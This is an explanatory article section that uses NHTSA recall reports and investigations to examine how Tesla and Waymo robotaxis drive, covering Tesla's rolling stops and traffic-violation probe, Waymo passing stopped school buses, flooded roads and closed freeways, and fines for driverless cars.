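Sherwood News' *Robotaxis actually rule* reports that Tesla's robotaxis run in the Bay Area and Austin, and to a lesser extent in Dallas and Houston, while Zoox has a limited service in San Francisco. The safety monitors in Tesla's cars, whom the same article mentions, make driving styles harder to compare, because they may cut short a long hesitation or a dangerous turn before an observer notices it. By August 2026, all three companies were expanding, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster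 than they can fix the problems*.

The best available evidence on Baidu's Apollo Go, one of the largest robotaxi services outside the United States, is about passengers. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) draws on user interviews and 22 rides by the researchers, 12 by one researcher alone and 10 by two together. They chose routes ranging from simple straight roads to complex intersections, in light and heavy traffic, and recorded their reactions as they rode. Most of the users they could recruit had ridden with Apollo Go, and many used robotaxis only occasionally.

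One researcher noted that the car kept reminding them to buckle up, then set off before they had fastened the belt. This might seem impatient, but it affected the passenger rather than other road users. The study aimed to improve the service's design and did not measure gaps or yielding, so it can't show whether Apollo Go's cars drive more assertively than Waymo's. Even if they did, the two fleets drive among different people, and taking a gap that looks bold in San Francisco may be ordinary in a Chinese city.

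## Recalls and investigations as evidence

When a manufacturer recalls a vehicle in the United States, it must describe the fault in writing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, which publishes the report. These reports can help explain why robotaxis drive as they do, which people can seldom tell from watching them. For driving software, a recall usually means sending the cars an update, which may not require a workshop visit.

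The recall form covers the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the affected software, the number of vehicles, a chronology and the remedy. The number of vehicles, which news reports tend to lead with, is often the least informative item. Every car with the same software has the same fault, so a larger recall may only mean a larger fleet. The affected software releases are more useful because they can show when a behaviour began. The manufacturer writes the report, and NHTSA's engineers may not have confirmed its explanation even when the report is published.

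NHTSA investigations gather the agency's own evidence from complaints, crash reports and news stories. They usually begin with a preliminary evaluation of a possible defect. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency moves to an engineering analysis once the evidence suggests the problem may be real and significant. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy worked. None of these steps is a finding against the company.

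### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's 2022 recall of a feature called "rolling stop" is an unusually clear record of a company choosing assertive driving. The feature belonged to Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla explained that a car could go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping, provided that seven conditions held:

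- The driver had enabled the feature in the FSD profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely. The feature saved very little time. A car that brakes to a stop from 5.6 mph and then returns to that speed, both at 2 m/s², loses 1.25 seconds plus the time it stands still.

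The conditions limit the danger, but the law requires a stop even at an empty junction. The Tartu policy had learned a similar habit without any such rule. Tesla's version was almost certainly deliberate, because the company could list its conditions and remove it by disabling one function. It is unclear from the report whether learned or hand-written software controlled the car once the conditions were met.

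Tesla released the rolling-stop feature in October 2020, met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. The company knew of no related crashes or injuries among the 53,822 cars. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues". The lack of known crashes is weak support for his claim, because the report doesn't give the number of rolling stops or near misses.

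A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD. Fortune (2023) cites examples of unsafe driving from the recall notice, including going straight from a turn-only lane and, again, failing to stop completely. Disabling the rolling stop had apparently not removed every cause of incomplete stops.

### Speed profiles and traffic violations

Tesla later gave drivers a choice of speed profiles, including one called "Mad Max". A selectable profile resembles reward conditioning, but Tesla could produce much the same effect with different limits on speed and following distance, so the profiles do not show how it trained the software. The name "Mad Max" also does not indicate how much smaller a gap the car accepts.

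NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD's traffic violations on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.9 million cars. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 reports, with a total of 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The table shows where the reports came from. Some complaints describe more than one kind of violation, so the rows overlap.

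| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or failing to respond properly to a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light cases, the car stopped and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This repetition suggests a local cause, such as confusing signals or a map error. The impatience that discounting encourages could also make a car run long red lights, but it should produce incidents at many junctions. NHTSA did not identify the cause.

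Two months later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was right, whether the system's perception conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The answers could help show whether the system failed in perception, by classifying a red light as green, or in its decision, by recognising the red light and planning to go anyway.

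NHTSA also requested the monthly distance driven with FSD engaged, which an analyst would need to calculate an incident rate. It asked for the software version in each incident but not specifically for the speed profile, so even complete answers might not show whether drivers who chose the "Mad Max" profile had more violations.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* reports that the deadline moved to February and that there were over 8,000 potential incidents to examine. These were not confirmed violations. As of November 2026, NHTSA appears not to have upgraded or closed the investigation, and no recall seems to have resulted from it.

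The public may never see the most useful answers. In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, nearly all of the 55 documents that Land Line found were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA did publish its main findings from that investigation. According to the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the software did not detect in time that its cameras were impaired, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. That is a perception fault, and a policy trained with a higher collision penalty could have made the same mistake.

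Newer records are harder to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes redacted federal records of three more deaths. Autopilot and FSD are different systems, so these crashes cannot simply be added to the FSD investigation.

NHTSA is also considering a petition, opened on 9 October 2026, about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 cars. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* describes the evidence as three videos and four incidents, but NHTSA's table suggests that the four incidents are one complaint and the same three videos. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. The cars might be speeding because they are allowed to exceed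 limits or because they fail to recognise when a school-zone limit applies.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* quotes NHTSA's account that the car stopped briefly, then turned across the front of the bus and drove down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, recorded in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

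Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car yielding to a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to make room while the bus still had its signals out.

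If Waymo's account is right, these cars stopped waiting too soon because they made a wrong prediction and gave way when they should not have. Their behaviour would have looked assertive to an observer, but making them more willing to give way could have made the problem worse.

The remedy changed the priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus with active signals outranks making way. This resembles a rulebook, but the report does not show whether engineers wrote the ranking as a rule or trained the policy to follow it. Waymo explained the mechanism in its description of the defect and left the cause field blank.

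The report covers 3,067 driving systems and 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025. In January 2026, Waymo said its cars handled "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000 a week, the 12 citations amount to about one in 1,200 encounters, but the true violation rate could be higher because not every violation leads to a citation.

School districts counted more:

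- Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives at least 19 violations in Austin since the start of the school year.
- Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 in Austin, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025.
- School Transportation News gives at least 24 in Austin by the middle of January.

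The Atlanta count begins three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Any violations there between May and August must have had another cause. Waymo's engineers were investigating an "increased" rate of such events, which implies that some had happened before. The remedy also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

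Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall report on 10 December, though news reports often date the fix to the recall. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin district reported five violations that month after Waymo's updates, but some of them may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. CBT News reports a further violation on 1 December, after the whole fleet had it.

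Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The worker was wrong, but the design contributed by allowing the car to proceed on one mistaken reply.

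On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation into Waymo school bus incidents and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

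A majority of incidents after the fix shows that the problem continued, but not that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. If the later incidents were spread over the 36 or so school weeks since then, they could outnumber the earlier ones even if the weekly rate had fallen by 70%. If they all happened in the 12 or so school weeks before March, the rate fell by at most a quarter. Both estimates assume that the earlier incidents all date from those nine weeks.

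Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That would support the more pessimistic estimate of the November fix and suggest that some later change worked. However, the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. By then it should be able to distinguish remote workers' mistakes from software errors.

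### Floods, closed freeways and a child near a school

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, so its perception worked at least in part. Waymo again left the cause blank. The car may have underestimated the depth, or may have lacked a rule that required it to stop when unsure.

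The school-bus recall covered software released over less than three months, which fits Waymo's account that an update introduced the fault. The flood recall covers 3,791 systems and goes back to March 2022, so the cars had probably never had an adequate response to deep water on fast roads. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep them away from such roads when flooding was likely, which reduces the danger but does not change how the policy responds to water.

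In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could drive into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* counts 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the cars did not recognise signs saying the ramps were closed. According to the recall notice, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given the wrong priority to avoiding it, or both. Better sign recognition would fix only the first problem.

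*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) describes a recall in November after Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo still had no final fix and kept its cars off freeways while it worked on one. The article is from a small technology site and needs confirmation from NHTSA's documents.

The collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 bears more directly on caution. A Waymo hit a child who was crossing the street near her elementary school, and she reported minor injuries. NHTSA initially reported that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later established from video that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed in front of that car.

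Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Blad, that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If this is accurate, the car reacted well. But the comparison starts with both drivers in the same situation, so it cannot show whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

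A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 before it hit her. With the same constant braking from the same point, it would have stopped in that distance from any speed below $\sqrt{17^2-6^2}$, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, it would have stopped just short of where it hit her. This calculation ignores reaction time, and a slower car would also have reached her path later. NHTSA is asking how the car is meant to behave in school zones at drop-off time, including how fast it should drive. That question concerns the driving policy, even though the case began as a collision with someone the sensors could not detect.

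### Tickets for a car with no driver

The Independent reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the Austin school district in Texas issued several $300 citations to the company itself for passing school buses.

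California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, created a different procedure. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue the company a notice of noncompliance rather than an ordinary ticket. The company must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants and can suspend permits for driverless cars. The notice records what the car did, but the officer cannot tell whether a bold driving policy, a missed sign or a faulty map caused it.

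A $300 fine could in principle be enough to change a single decision. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a 30-second wait costs about 17 cents, while the expected fine would be 30 cents even if only one violation in 1,000 led to a citation. But the policy does not learn from the fine directly, so engineers have to turn it into a penalty in the reward, new training examples or a rule. Twelve citations at $300 would cost Waymo only $3,600 in total.

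The penalties for failing to answer NHTSA are much larger. In a letter to Tesla, the agency warned of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties give a company a reason to disclose information, but not to change how its cars drive. Recalls affect the software more directly because the company must remedy the defect in every affected car, but it chooses the remedy and does not have to publish the reward or training data.

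### Telling assertive driving from error

Recall and investigation records can sometimes rule out an explanation. Tesla's rolling stop was not caused by a failure to detect the stop sign, and Waymo's car in the flood had detected the water. The records are much less useful for showing that a learned policy accepts too much risk, because none of the documents discussed here gives a reward weight, a collision penalty or the car's estimate of the collision probability before it moved. Even "wrong priority" could mean a badly ranked rule, a badly weighted reward or something the policy learned from human drivers.

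Recalls also give a skewed picture of driving style, because recall law concerns safety risks. The Waymo recalls listed by Geo News involve school buses, floods, construction zones, poles and a towed vehicle. None is for waiting too long or blocking a junction, although Waymo's cars have done both. An analyst who used only recalls would conclude that driving software is mostly too bold or fails to notice things, partly because excessive caution rarely leads to a recall.

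A company could separate the causes by replaying an incident in simulation. For a red-light violation, engineers would first correct only the car's reading of the signal. If the car then stopped, the original error was in perception. If it still ran the light, they could change its prediction of other road users, and then its rules or reward weights, until it stopped. Some incidents would need more than one correction. NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the information needed to begin such a test, including what the car perceived and what it planned, but running the test would also require the driving software.
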